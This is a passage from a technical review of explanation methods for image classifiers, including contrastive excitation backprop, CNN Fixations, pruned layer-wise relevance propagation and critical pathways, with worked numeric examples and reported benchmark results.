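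Tests on the hard VOC cases show that the subtraction works only if relevance is normalised at every neuron. Without this normalisation, the contrastive version's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, slightly below that of always pointing at the centre. Normalising only the two finished maps before subtracting them gave 58.1%, still below the method without subtraction. Subtraction also raised deconvolution's accuracy from 49.4% to 67.7%, but made no difference to CAM. It cannot be used with gradient magnitude, which is the same for a neuron and its reversed copy.

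The contrastive version did badly at drawing a box around the main object in an ImageNet picture. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. The error rate was 38.7% for the plain walker, 41.6% for the gradient, 57.0% for the contrastive version and 57.8% for LRP. Zhang and colleagues explain that the subtraction tends to leave only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to place a single point on the object but not to find its edges.

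Some misses may reflect what the network learned. The contrastive map for one object sometimes highlighted another that often appears with it, such as a faucet with a sink. Another classifier's map for the tag "father" concentrated on the child in the picture, which suggests that the classifier recognised fathers partly by the presence of a child.

### Relevance as a measure on walks

The random walk describes z-plus exactly, but it cannot describe rules with negative shares. Under the basic rule, the four neurons receive 0.75, 0.375, 0.125 and −0.25 of the relevance. These shares add up to 1, but −0.25 cannot be the probability of a step. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) keeps the arithmetic of probability but allows negative numbers.

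Their basic unit is a walk, which passes through one neuron in each layer. The relevance of a walk is the product of the fractions along it and the relevance of the output neuron where it starts:

R(n₀, n₁, …, n_L) = R(n₀ | n₁) · R(n₁ | n₂) · … · R(n_{L−1} | n_L) · R(n_L)

Here n₀ is a pixel, n_L is an output neuron, and R(n₀ | n₁) is the fraction of n₁'s relevance that goes to n₀. The relevance of any set of walks is the sum of their relevances, and all walks together have relevance 1. A neuron's relevance is the total relevance of the walks that pass through it.

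The framework can also compute the joint relevance of several neurons. In the earlier example, neuron p had a score of 0.4, of which 0.3 came through the first neuron in the layer above, so the joint relevance of those two neurons is 0.3. An ordinary heatmap shows only p's total of 0.4.

Adding up walks one at a time would be slow. One network that Xiong and colleagues tested has 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, which gives 784 · 256 · 128, or about 25.7 million, walks to each output neuron. Going down layer by layer and adding up the relevance at each neuron takes only about 234,000 multiplications. This is the usual LRP calculation, and Xiong and colleagues prove that it is a case of message passing, a standard algorithm for computing probabilities. A walk can also combine different rules. For VGG-16, Xiong and colleagues used epsilon in the fully connected layers,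 z-plus in the convolutional layers and the flat rule at the input.

The epsilon rule does not quite fit the framework, because it removes relevance as it passes down through the layers, so the total is no longer 1. Normalising the shares at each neuron restores the total but also undoes the rule's effect. With ε = 8, the example has shares of 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1. Dividing them by their sum, 4, gives the basic rule's fractions again.

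For rules that conserve relevance, a heatmap for a single class stays the same apart from its scale. The benefit lies in measuring how neurons in different layers work together, and the experiments tested that. Xiong and colleagues removed two groups of neurons, separately and together, and calculated how much of the class score depended on both:

C = f − f(without group 1) − f(without group 2) + f(without both)

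They then computed the correlation between this number and the joint relevance. In the small network, trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.46 for the sum of the individual neurons' relevances. For pairs of channels in VGG-16, on 100 ImageNet pictures, the correlation was 0.53, and the sum's was practically zero. The advantage was much smaller when the groups were clusters of similar activations, at 0.40 against 0.33. The sum is also a weak baseline for this test, since it has no term for what two groups do together.

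## CNN Fixations: tracing a prediction back to a set of points

*CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) traces a prediction back to the image by updating a list of neurons, without passing down relevance values. The list starts with only the output neuron of the predicted class. At each layer, the method replaces the neurons on the list with the neurons in the layer below that supported them, until the list is a set of pixels. These pixels are called fixations, after the spots where a person's eyes rest when looking at a scene. Blurring them produces a heatmap.

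### The rule for each type of layer

The program needs only the network's weights and the activations from one ordinary run on the picture. It computes no gradients.

In a fully connected layer, the program calculates the contribution z_ij of each lower neuron i to each listed neuron j and keeps the lower neurons with z_ij > 0.

The rule for convolutional layers is much stricter. A neuron there reads its window of the layer below in every channel, a channel being the grid of activations that one filter produces. The program adds up the contributions in each channel and keeps only the channel with the largest sum:

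c* = argmax_c Σ_p a_cp w_cp

Here a_cp is the activation at position p of the window in channel c, and w_cp is its weight. The program then keeps one location in the winning channel, either where the channel is most active or at the same x and y coordinates as the neuron above. Mopuri and colleagues found little difference between the two and kept the coordinates unchanged in all their experiments, although their printed algorithm uses the most active location.

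In a pooling layer, the point moves to the largest activation in the window. This is exact for max-pooling, because the layer passes on only that value. Average pooling uses every value in the window, so the same rule discards all but one of them.

Residual networks such as ResNet-101 consist of blocks that add the output of a few convolutional layers to an unchanged copy of the block's input. The program compares the two terms and traces back only the larger. If they are 5.1 and 4.9, the explanation omits almost half of the sum. GoogLeNet and DenseNet place the outputs of different branches side by side instead of adding them, so each channel comes from a single branch and the program doesn't have to choose between them.

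At the image itself, the program merges the points from the red, green and blue channels.

### A trace through two layers

Suppose the four neurons with contributions of 6, 3, 1 and −2 feed the output neuron for "rooster". They belong to a convolutional layer with two channels, A and B, and, for simplicity, a single row of positions. At position 2, A contributes 6 and B contributes 3, while at position 5, A contributes −2 and B contributes 1. The fully connected rule keeps the three neurons with positive contributions.

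Each of these reads three neighbouring positions in two lower channels, P and Q. The table gives the contributions from left to right.

| Listed neuron | From P | Sum for P | From Q | Sum for Q | New point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, position 2 | 1, 4, −2 | 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | Q, position 2 |
| B, position 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | Q, position 2 |
| B, position 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | P, position 5 |

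P makes the largest single contribution, 4, to the first neuron, but the program chooses Q because Q's sum is larger. The first two neurons lead to the same point, so the program deletes the duplicate. Two points remain, at positions 2 and 5.

With a relevance of 8 at the output, z-plus would assign 7.2 units to positions 1 to 3 and 0.8 units to positions 4 to 6. CNN Fixations marks one point in each region, so its output does not show this nine-to-one difference.

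### What the density of points measures

Conservation doesn't apply to a list of points, because the points have no amounts to add up. The number of points can grow in the fully connected layers and can only stay the same or shrink in the convolutional ones. Multiplying the output neuron's weights by ten would raise the class score but leave the points unchanged, so a point doesn't show how much of the score it accounts for. The points also can't show evidence against the class.

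Mopuri and colleagues acknowledge that all supporting neurons count equally, but argue that the density of the points reflects importance, since repeated evidence puts more points in a region. Removing duplicates undermines this argument. In the fully connected layers, the program adds neurons to the list without checking for repeats, so the list records how many upper neurons each lower neuron supported. The convolutional step deletes the repeats, and from then on a point counts the same however many paths reach it. Density therefore measures how many different points remain close together. When many neurons at one location depend on the same lower channel, they leave fewer points than if each depended on a different one.

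Keeping the coordinates unchanged also limits where the points can go. In VGG-16, they can change position only in the five max-pooling layers, which reduce the picture from 224 by 224 positions to a grid of 7 by 7. A point that starts in one cell must end in the corresponding block of 32 by 32 pixels. The fully connected layers therefore determine which of the 49 blocks receive points, and the max-pooling layers determine where in a block the points fall. The grid has 512 channels, so a block of 1,024 pixels can contain at most 512 points.

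The cut-off at zero may remove very little in VGG-16's three consecutive fully connected layers. A lower neuron stays on the list if it supports at least one listed neuron above. If each weight were equally likely to be positive or negative, an active neuron would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of supporting none of ten listed neurons. With hundreds on the list, almost every active neuron would stay, whatever class the trace had started from. Trained weights are not random in this way, so measurements are needed to show how far this happens in a real network. ResNet-101 is less prone to this problem because it has only one fully connected layer.

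### Settings before and after the trace

Mopuri and colleagues state that the trace from output to image has no hyperparameters, meaning settings that the user must choose. The user has no numbers to tune during the trace, but the method still depends on several fixed choices that could have been different, including the cut-off at zero and the limit of one channel per convolutional step.

*Per-Pixel Feedback for improving Semantic Segmentation* (Ganeshan, 2017), a thesis Babu co-supervised, described CNN Fixations while the paper was still under review. In the thesis's description, the program keeps the K largest contributors instead of all positive ones. In the four-neuron example, K = 1 keeps only the first neuron and K = 2 keeps the first two, while the cut-off at zero keeps three.

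After the trace, the program removes outliers using two settings that Mopuri and colleagues tuned on held-out pictures. It keeps a point only if at least 5% of all points lie within a circle around it. The circle's radius is 9 to 11% of the picture's diagonal, depending on the network. In a square picture, such a circle covers between 5.1% and 7.6% of the area. Points scattered evenly over the picture would therefore mostly survive, except near the edges, and the filter removes only those in sparser regions.

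The program predicts an object's position by drawing a box around the points that survive the filter. Without the filter, one stray point could stretch the box across the picture. The heatmap also depends on the width of the blur, since a wide blur merges into a blob the dots that a narrow one leaves separate.

### Localisation experiments

The largest experiment used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A box counted as correct only if it passed the overlap test that Zhang and colleagues used and the network's top prediction was correct. Every error rate therefore includes misclassifications, which no explanation method can prevent. The table gives the error rates, in percent, that Mopuri and colleagues report for five networks.

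| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 65.2 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 67.5 |
| CAM | 67.2 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 71.2 | 56.5 | 74.3 | 64.8 | 75.3 |
| Excitation backprop, contrastive | 72.3 | 64.2 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 65.0 |
| CNN Fixations | 65.7 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 | 56.7 |

CAM works only on networks that average each channel just before the final layer. AlexNet and VGG-16 therefore had to be modified and retrained to produce the CAM figures. The modified networks recognise objects less accurately, and Mopuri and colleagues do not consider the figures comparable. Grad-CAM avoids CAM's restriction by using gradients to weight the channels.

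CNN Fixations has the lowest error on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet and the second lowest on the other three networks, which supports the paper's claim that the method works consistently across architectures. But of the three networks that CAM can explain without modification, CAM has the lowest error on two, including ResNet-101, where it leads by six points.

The comparison somewhat favours CNN Fixations. It includes only the contrastive version of excitation backprop, which Zhang and colleagues had already found to produce much worse boxes than the plain version. CAM and Grad-CAM also used the box thresholds from their original papers, while Mopuri and colleagues tuned their outlier filter on held-out pictures. None of their comparisons includes LRP.

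A second experiment compared individual pixels instead of boxes. It used Graz-2, a dataset of bikes, cars and people with 150 test pictures per class. A VGG-16 network was retrained to recognise the three classes. The researchers blurred the points into a map and used the training pictures to choose the best threshold for each method. They measured precision at the level where it equals recall. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map highlights.

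| Method | Bike | Car | Person | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 39.5 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 36.9 |
| Excitation backprop, contrastive | 61.8 | 46.8 | 44.0 | 50.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 65.7 | 56.6 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| Cholakkal and colleagues | 67.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
| CNN Fixations | 71.2 | 62.2 | 61.3 | 64.9 |

Cholakkal and colleagues designed their method for this kind of task. Mopuri and colleagues attribute the result to resolution, because methods such as Grad-CAM enlarge a coarse map to the size of the picture. But resolution cannot fully explain it, since the gradient assigns a value to every pixel and still comes last.

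The advantage over the gradient disappeared in a third test. This test used GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, to mark objects in PASCAL VOC 2007 pictures with a single box each, although the two datasets have different categories. CNN Fixations and the gradient both reached a mean recall of 0.32 and a mean precision of 0.36. CAM scored slightly lower, at 0.30 and 0.33.

All three experiments measure localisation, and the results show that the points tend to lie on the object. Mopuri and colleagues did not use pixel-flipping or any other test of faithfulness, so the results do not show whether the class score depends on those pixels more than on others.

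Mopuri and colleagues released code for AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-101. A separate implementation by StianHanssen, *CNN-Fixations-PyTorch*, illustrates the method with pictures of the digits 0 and 9. It shows that a programmer can rebuild the method from the paper, but examples of two digits do not test the published error rates.

### Wrong predictions and untrained networks

Some of the paper's examples suggest that the points depend on the predicted class. VGG-16 classified an ImageNet picture labelled "suit" as "loafer". The picture contained both, and the points lay on the shoe. In another picture, labelled "binoculars", the network recognised a macaque instead, and the points lay on the macaque. These are a few selected pictures, but they are relevant evidence because a method that highlighted every object would also have marked the suit and the binoculars.

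Mopuri and colleagues also applied the method to an untrained VGG-16 network with random weights. The points still gathered in what they call meaningful locations, while the gradient methods produced nothing useful. They present this as an advantage because it could help researchers compare architectures before training, but it is a reason for caution when using the method to explain predictions. This network has learned no classes, so the points must reflect where the picture activates it. This would be expected if the method kept nearly all active neurons when tracing back through the fully connected layers.

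Mopuri and colleagues also tested pictures with adversarial noise, which is almost invisible to people but changes the network's prediction. The noise changed the prediction from "porcupine" to "marmoset", but the points stayed on the animal. They call this robustness. The network may have based its wrong answer on the animal's pixels, in which case the explanation is correct. But the points would also have stayed there if they hardly depended on the class, and the examples don't show which is true.

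### Extension to segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel instead of one class to the whole picture. To explain why such a network found a cat, Ganeshan starts the trace from all output positions labelled "cat". These networks have no fully connected layers, so the cut-off at zero does not apply. At each convolutional step, the program keeps the K largest contributors, which may lie at different positions.

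Choosing K, the number of contributors followed at each step, was difficult because the number of paths grows as K^m over m layers. Ganeshan examined more than 200,000 points from five pictures and estimated that capturing half of each neuron's activation could require about 15 contributors per step. Over five layers, that would give 15⁵, or about 760,000, paths from each starting point. Ganeshan settled for a smaller K that increases with resolution. The estimate also indicates how much a trace loses if it follows only one neuron at each step. CNN Fixations loses less than that when it chooses a channel, because it compares sums over the whole window, but it still ignores every other channel.

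Ganeshan tested the method on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, using DeepLab, a segmentation network based on VGG-16. DeepLab contains atrous convolutions, whose filters sample pixels with gaps between them and so cover a larger area. More points fell outside the object when they were allowed to move sideways in these layers than when they were not. Ganeshan concluded that some of the strongest contributions came from the surroundings. If so, preventing sideways movement improves localisation partly by hiding surroundings that the network used. Ganeshan preferred to allow movement only in the ordinary convolutions, though mainly because the points looked better.

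The share of points on the object was also lower for classes that DeepLab segmented poorly. The network may have relied on the wrong parts of pictures from those classes, or the trace may have been less accurate for them.

In a few pictures, Ganeshan covered distinctive parts of an animal, such as its face. DeepLab still found most of the visible body, but in the cat example, the "cat" activation decreased across the rest of the animal. This comes closer to testing faithfulness than counting points inside an outline does. A stronger test would also cover an equally large part of the body that the method had not marked and compare the two drops in activation.

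## Thresholds inside the backward pass: pruned relevance propagation and critical pathways

CNN Fixations and pruned layer-wise relevance propagation (PLRP) both select neurons at every layer, but CNN Fixations discards the size of their contributions, while PLRP assigns relevance to the neurons it keeps. PLRP applies an ordinary propagation rule, removes the neurons with the least relevance and redistributes their relevance among the others. Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues developed the method in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2024) because viewers of a heatmap usually have to tell important features from noise themselves, which is often possible with a photograph but hardly possible with a DNA sequence.

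Earlier variants of LRP filtered neurons by criteria such as a positive gradient or a link to a particular concept, whereas PLRP filters them by relevance. PLRP leaves the network unchanged and removes neurons only from the explanation of one image, so it can drop a neuron when explaining a rooster and keep it when explaining a tiger cat. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) instead uses relevance to shrink the network, and permanently removes units with little relevance.

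### A cut-off measured in relevance

The program works down from the output. In each layer, it:

1. applies the propagation rule to get provisional relevances;
2. sorts them from smallest to largest;
3. removes neurons from the bottom of the list as long as their combined relevance is at most a fraction p of the layer's total;
4. redistributes the removed relevance among the remaining neurons;
5. passes the result on to the next layer.

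The cut-off θ is the relevance of the last neuron removed:

θ = max { r_m : r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m ≤ p · Σ_i r_i }

where r_1 ≤ r_2 ≤ … are the sorted relevances. Only neurons above θ stay. If even the smallest relevance exceeds the allowance, θ is zero.

In the four-neuron example, z-plus gives 4.8, 2.4, 0.8 and 0. With p = 15%, the program may remove up to 1.2 of the 8 units. It removes the neuron with 0.8, but adding the one with 2.4 would bring the total to 3.2, so it stops there. Dividing the 0.8 units in proportion to the remaining relevances gives 5.33 and 2.67. The layer lost 10% of its relevance, not 15%, because p is only an upper limit. (Exact ties are an exception. If ten neurons had exactly a tenth of the relevance each, the cut-off would equal that tenth and the formula would remove all ten.)

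The fraction p is a share of a layer's relevance, not a number of neurons, because nobody knows in advance how evenly that relevance is distributed. Suppose two layers have 100 neurons each. In the first, ten neurons hold 91% of the relevance and the other 90 hold 0.1% each, while in the second, every neuron holds about 1%. Removing the weakest 50 neurons would discard 5% of the first layer's relevance and almost half of the second's. With p = 15%, the program removes 90 neurons from the first layer and about 15 from the second, and neither layer loses more than 15% of its relevance.

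Other researchers use the same criterion. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the smallest set of neurons that covers at least q% of a layer's relevance, so p = 15% corresponds to q = 85%. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces the errors of language models, offers a choice between one cut-off for the whole network and a fixed share of relevance in each layer. It recommends the single cut-off only when relevances are similar in size across all layers.

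### Separate signs and an unpruned input

PLRP prunes positive and negative relevance separately. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, for example, gives the four neurons relevances of 9.6, 4.8, 1.6 and −8. If these were sorted in a single list from lowest to highest, the running totals would be −8, −6.4, −1.6 and 8. The first three totals are below the allowance of 1.2, so the program would delete the strongest evidence against the class and two of the three neurons that support it.

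With separate lists, the positive relevance totals 16 and its allowance is 2.4. The program removes the 1.6 and rescales the other two to 10.67 and 5.33. The negative list contains only the −8, which exceeds its allowance of 1.2 in magnitude, so it stays. The total is still 8. Each sign can also have its own p.

The program doesn't prune the pixels. They are the last layer relevance reaches, so removing their smallest relevances would only threshold the finished heatmap, which needs no change to the propagation. A pixel can still end up with no relevance if pruning has removed every neuron through which relevance could reach it.

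### Two ways to redistribute the removed relevance

The simpler version, PLRP-λ, multiplies all remaining relevances by the same factor:

λ = (relevance before pruning) / (relevance after pruning)

If pruning uses up its whole allowance, λ is 1/(1 − p). The other version, PLRP-M, applies the propagation rule a second time, with the activations of the removed neurons set to zero:

R_i = Σ_j ( m_i z_ij / Σ_k m_k z_kj ) R_j

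where m_i is 1 for a neuron that stays and 0 for one that goes. With a single upper neuron and z-plus, both versions give 5.33 and 2.67. They differ once several upper neurons share the same lower ones.

We can extend the example by naming its upper neuron A and adding another upper neuron, B, with relevance 2. The second lower neuron contributes 3 to B, the third contributes 1, and the other two contribute nothing.

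| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Fourth neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |
| From B | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Before pruning | 4.8 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 10 |
| PLRP-λ | 5.52 | 4.48 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PLRP-M | 5.33 | 4.67 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The allowance is now 1.5, so the third neuron is pruned again. B had sent it 0.5 units of relevance, which PLRP-M redirects to the second neuron, B's only other contributor. PLRP-λ pools all removed relevance and gives more than half of it to the first neuron, which contributed nothing to B. PLRP-M is therefore closer to ordinary LRP, where relevance moves only between connected neurons.

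PLRP-M can fail when it prunes a neuron's only contributor. Suppose B had a relevance of 0.4 and the third neuron were its only contributor. The third neuron would have 1.2 of 8.4 units, just under the allowance of 1.26, so PLRP-M would prune it. The formula for redistributing B's relevance would then divide zero by zero. PLRP-λ would instead rescale the other two neurons to 5.6 and 2.8. Most neurons in a convolutional network have hundreds of inputs, so this failure should be rare when p is small.

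A more common problem is that PLRP-M can reverse the sign of a neuron's relevance. For example, an upper neuron might have a relevance of 0.5 and receive contributions of 6, 1 and −6.5 from three lower neurons. The basic rule assigns them relevances of 6, 1 and −6.5. With p = 15%, pruning removes the contribution of 1, and the sum of the contributions drops from 0.5 to −0.5. PLRP-M then assigns −6 to the neuron that supported the class most and 6.5 to the one that opposed it, while PLRP-λ assigns them 7 and −6.5. The z-plus rule keeps the sum from changing sign, but a neuron that receives positive relevance from one upper neuron and negative relevance from another can still change sign when its shares of the two change. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues found reversed signs in their heatmaps and consider them one reason PLRP-M did worse on several measures.

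The effect of pruning accumulates across the layers of a deep network. VGG-16 has 15 layers of neurons between the pixels and the output. If each lost the full 15% of its relevance and none was redistributed, only 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%, would reach the pixels. PLRP-λ compensates by multiplying the relevance of every surviving path by about 11. The pixel relevances still add up to the class score, but each pixel's share depends heavily on which other paths were pruned.

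### Letting each picture set its own cut-off

A separate p for every layer would mean tuning some 15 numbers for VGG-16, and the best values might differ from picture to picture. PLRP can instead determine the cut-off during propagation from the sparsity gain:

sparsity gain = (increase in sparsity) / (additional fraction of relevance removed)

The program removes neurons in ascending order of relevance and stops when the gain falls below a minimum. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues suggest 1 as a natural minimum, because below 1 each extra unit of sparsity loses more than one unit of relevance.

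Their definition allows any measure that rises with sparsity. The simplest is the fraction of neurons with no relevance. Removing the neuron with relevance 0.8 in the example raises this fraction by 0.25 and loses 10% of the total relevance, so the gain is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. Removing the neuron with relevance 2.4 as well would raise the fraction by another 0.25 but lose another 30%, a gain of only 0.25/0.30 ≈ 0.83, so the program stops after the first removal.

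With this measure, the gain equals the layer's average relevance divided by the neuron's relevance, so a minimum gain of 1 removes every neuron below the average. This removes little of the relevance when a few neurons dominate, but much more when relevance is nearly even. If the four neurons had 2.2, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8, the program would remove the last two and with them 46% of the relevance, although they matter almost as much as the others. The criterion needs only one setting for the whole network instead of one per layer, but someone still has to choose it.

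### What pruning does to heatmaps of photographs

Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tested PLRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with the composite of Kohlbrenner and colleagues as the unpruned baseline. They varied p from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and tried both versions of PLRP, each with and without the sparsity gain. The main dataset was ECSSD, in which a detailed mask marks the most eye-catching object in each picture. They repeated the tests of sparsity, robustness and faithfulness on 3,900 ImageNet pictures from all classes, but did not measure localisation there because ImageNet's bounding boxes include many background pixels.

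Robustness is how little the heatmap changes when the picture changes slightly. The researchers measured it with a Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio of heatmap change to picture change across many small random changes to the picture. They measured faithfulness by pixel-flipping, using the area under the class-score curve, where smaller is better. They published the results as curves, and those for ECSSD are described below.

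| Measure | PLRP-λ against unpruned LRP | PLRP-M against unpruned LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | much higher | higher, but rises more slowly |
| Entropy | much lower | lower, but falls more slowly |
| Relevance mass accuracy | higher, then declines at high p | higher, but less than PLRP-λ |
| Robustness | better at every p | better, except at a few settings |
| Faithfulness | slightly worse | slightly worse from about p = 0.3, not worse below |

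The Gini index and relevance mass accuracy both rose steeply for p below 0.2. The ImageNet results for sparsity, robustness and faithfulness followed the same pattern.

The higher Gini index is weak evidence for the method, since removing small relevances and enlarging large ones will almost always raise it. The gain in localisation is more informative. It means the removed relevance lay outside the object more often than inside it, which pruning does not guarantee. At high p, the accuracy fell again because pruning began to remove neurons that respond to the object. However, the ECSSD masks show what attracts a person's eye, which may not be what the network used or even the class it predicted.

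The robustness result is a little surprising, because a tiny change in relevance can push a neuron below the cut-off and remove it entirely. But that neuron has less relevance than any that stays, so losing it may not change the heatmap much. The test used only ten pictures, since each required many random changes.

Faithfulness was the one measure that worsened, though only slightly at small p. With p = 0.15, the class score fell about as steeply as for unpruned LRP while the most relevant pixels were being destroyed, and the difference appeared later, among pixels of minor importance. This is to be expected, because the test destroys pixels in order of relevance and pruning leaves many of them tied at zero. Unpruned LRP still gives these pixels different values, and some of what looks like noise in its heatmaps evidently helps to predict how the score will change.

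Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues argue that the relative loss of faithfulness is small compared with the gain in sparsity and localisation. These measures have no common unit, so the comparison depends on how much one values each. PLRP-λ with p between 0.1 and 0.2 suits someone who wants to see which few regions mattered most, because it provides most of the gain in sparsity and localisation with little loss of faithfulness. PLRP-M with p below 0.3 is safer for someone who needs the full ranking of pixels, because it made heatmaps sparser without a measured loss of faithfulness. The best p is still an open question and probably depends on the network and the task.

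The researchers also tested PLRP on two small networks trained on synthetic DNA sequences of 250 letters. Both versions generally concentrated relevance on the patterns known to determine the class. In one sequence, PLRP-λ kept some letters in these patterns even though LRP had given them less relevance than noise elsewhere. A threshold on the finished LRP explanation could not have kept those letters without also keeping the noise.

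### Keeping a fixed percentage of neurons

A simpler relevance filter appeared in 2021 with a PyTorch implementation of LRP for VGG networks. It keeps the largest k% of the relevances in each layer and sets the others to zero. The z-plus rule then propagates the remaining relevance to the layer below. Unlike PLRP, the filter sets its cutoff by the number of neurons and does not redistribute the relevance it removes.

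In the example, k = 50 keeps 4.8 and 2.4 and loses 10% of the relevance, while k = 25 keeps only 4.8 and loses 40%. The loss depends on how relevance is distributed, and it accumulates from layer to layer. The number of neurons kept also varies with the size of the layer. With k = 5, the filter keeps about 200 of the 4,096 neurons in one of VGG-16's fully connected layers, but about 160,000 of the 3.2 million in its first convolutional layer.

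Losing relevance matters little for how a heatmap looks, because a display normally rescales the colours, but it does matter for reading a pixel's relevance as a share of the class score. PLRP-λ's uniform rescaling would restore the total without changing the relative brightness of the pixels. For a rule without negative relevance, such as z-plus, any visible difference between the two methods would therefore come from which neurons they keep.

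The only evidence for the filter comes from examples. In a street scene with a castle in the background, plain z-plus spread relevance widely and marked a traffic light in the corner as strongly relevant. With k = 5, almost everything but the castle turned black, including the traffic light. No test established whether the light had affected the score, so it is unclear whether the filtered map explains the class "castle" better or only looks as if it does.

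Winner-take-all is at the far end of this scale. The 2023 survey *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a variant of LRP by Huber and colleagues that uses argmax to select only the most relevant neurons in each convolutional layer.

### Pathways that preserve the output

One could also choose which neurons to keep by removing as many as possible without changing the network's output. A pathway is a set of neurons that connects the image to the output, and several researchers have looked for the smallest pathway that suffices for a prediction. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines critical neurons in this way. Because a network can have millions of neurons, the paper's search keeps or removes whole channels.

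Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, call this the pruning objective. In symbols, one looks for a mask m of zeros and ones that minimises

L( f(x), f(x; m ⊙ a) ), with at most κ ones in m

where a contains all activations, m ⊙ a sets the masked ones to zero, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. Wang and colleagues had approximated this in 2018 by attaching an adjustable gate to each channel and training the gates separately for every picture, with a penalty that pushes them towards zero. They could close about 87% of VGG-16 on ImageNet and still get the same prediction.

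Khakzar and colleagues show that such a pathway may not contain what originally determined the prediction. The reason is dead neurons, which have zero activation for the given image. A dead neuron has a Shapley value of zero, where the Shapley value averages a neuron's effect on the output over all combinations of the other neurons in its layer. It does not contribute to the output, but removing other neurons can make it active.

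Suppose the score for "rooster" is 6 and comes entirely from neuron C, which responds to the comb. Another neuron, D, receives contributions of 3 and −5, which sum to −2, so the ReLU sets D to zero. Removing C and the neuron that contributed −5 raises D's input to 3. If D's weight to the output is 2, it adds 6 to the score. The score is unchanged, but the remaining pathway includes D, which was inactive before pruning, and omits C, which responds to the comb.

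To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm that deliberately looks for bad pathways. It scores each neuron by the estimated effect of removing it:

s_i = | a_i · ∂f/∂a_i |

The algorithm removes the neuron with the lowest nonzero score, recalculates all scores and repeats. Dead neurons have a score of zero, so they stay, and some become active as other neurons are removed. The researchers ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures until 10% of the neurons were left. About 69% of these had originally been dead.

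An algorithm designed to fail shows only that the objective permits bad solutions, so the result for Wang and colleagues' gates is more important. When all gates started fully open, about 8% of the neurons in the selected tenth had originally been dead. Starting the gates at random values produced pathways that overlapped much less with the originally active neurons. Wang and colleagues did not discuss their choice to start with open gates, but it may explain why their pathways looked meaningful.

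### Selecting neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking neurons by their contribution in the intact network and keeping the highest-ranked. Their first method, NeuronMCT, uses the same score |a_i · ∂f/∂a_i| as the deliberately bad algorithm, but calculates it only once, before removing any neurons. A dead neuron scores zero, so it cannot enter the pathway if enough other neurons have positive scores. Neither of their methods selects dead neurons, but this follows from how the methods are defined and is not an experimental finding.

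In a ReLU network, NeuronMCT's score is simply a neuron's absolute relevance under the basic rule with biases in the denominator.

The second version, NeuronIntGrad, averages the gradient while the activation increases from zero to its actual value:

c_i = a_i · ∫₀¹ ∂f(α a_i)/∂a_i dα

NeuronIntGrad uses 50 steps in practice, whereas NeuronMCT needs one. Averaging over the steps accounts for the fact that a neuron's effect may change as it becomes more active. The contributions within a layer add up to the difference between the output and what the output would be if the whole layer were zero.

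Both versions rank all neurons of the network together, while PLRP prunes each layer separately. A single ranking tends to favour small layers. If two layers contribute similar totals, each of 3.2 million neurons in a convolutional layer will on average contribute far less than each of 4,096 in a fully connected one. A cut-off for the whole network can then remove most of the convolutional layer, which PLRP's per-layer allowance would prevent.

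*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the effective path to detect manipulated pictures. This earlier method also selects by contribution but takes less computation. Like CNN Fixations, it traces a list of neurons down from the predicted class. For each neuron on the list, it keeps the fewest contributions that add up to at least a fraction θ of the neuron's input. In the four-neuron example, where the input is 8, θ = 0.5 requires 4 units and keeps only the contribution of 6. With θ = 0.9, the two largest contributions are enough. The same two are enough with θ = 1, because the negative contribution lowers the total that the others must reach.

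With θ = 0.5, the combined paths of all training pictures used 17.2% of the connections in VGG-16, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4. Accuracy dropped as soon as Qiu and colleagues deactivated parts of these paths. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the paths for two different digits shared about half of their connections on average, with more overlap for 5 and 8, which look alike, and less for 1. The cut-off evidently leaves enough information to tell classes apart, at least in a network this small. Since the trace uses activations from the intact network, it can't select a dead neuron either. It also needs no training for each picture.

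### Testing what a pathway contains

To see what a pathway responds to, Khakzar and colleagues generated pictures that maximised the network's output using only the selected neurons. In one example, which started from a photograph of figs, 98% of the neurons were removed. The pathways selected by contribution produced pictures of figs, while those selected by the pruning objective produced something like noise, except for the version with initially open gates.

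The researchers also visualised the most important neuron that each method selected in the last convolutional layer for a picture of a bird. For both contribution methods, it responded to birds' eyes. For the initially open gates, it responded to feathers, and for the other methods, it had no visible connection with the picture. These are single examples, but they agree with the measurements of dead neurons.

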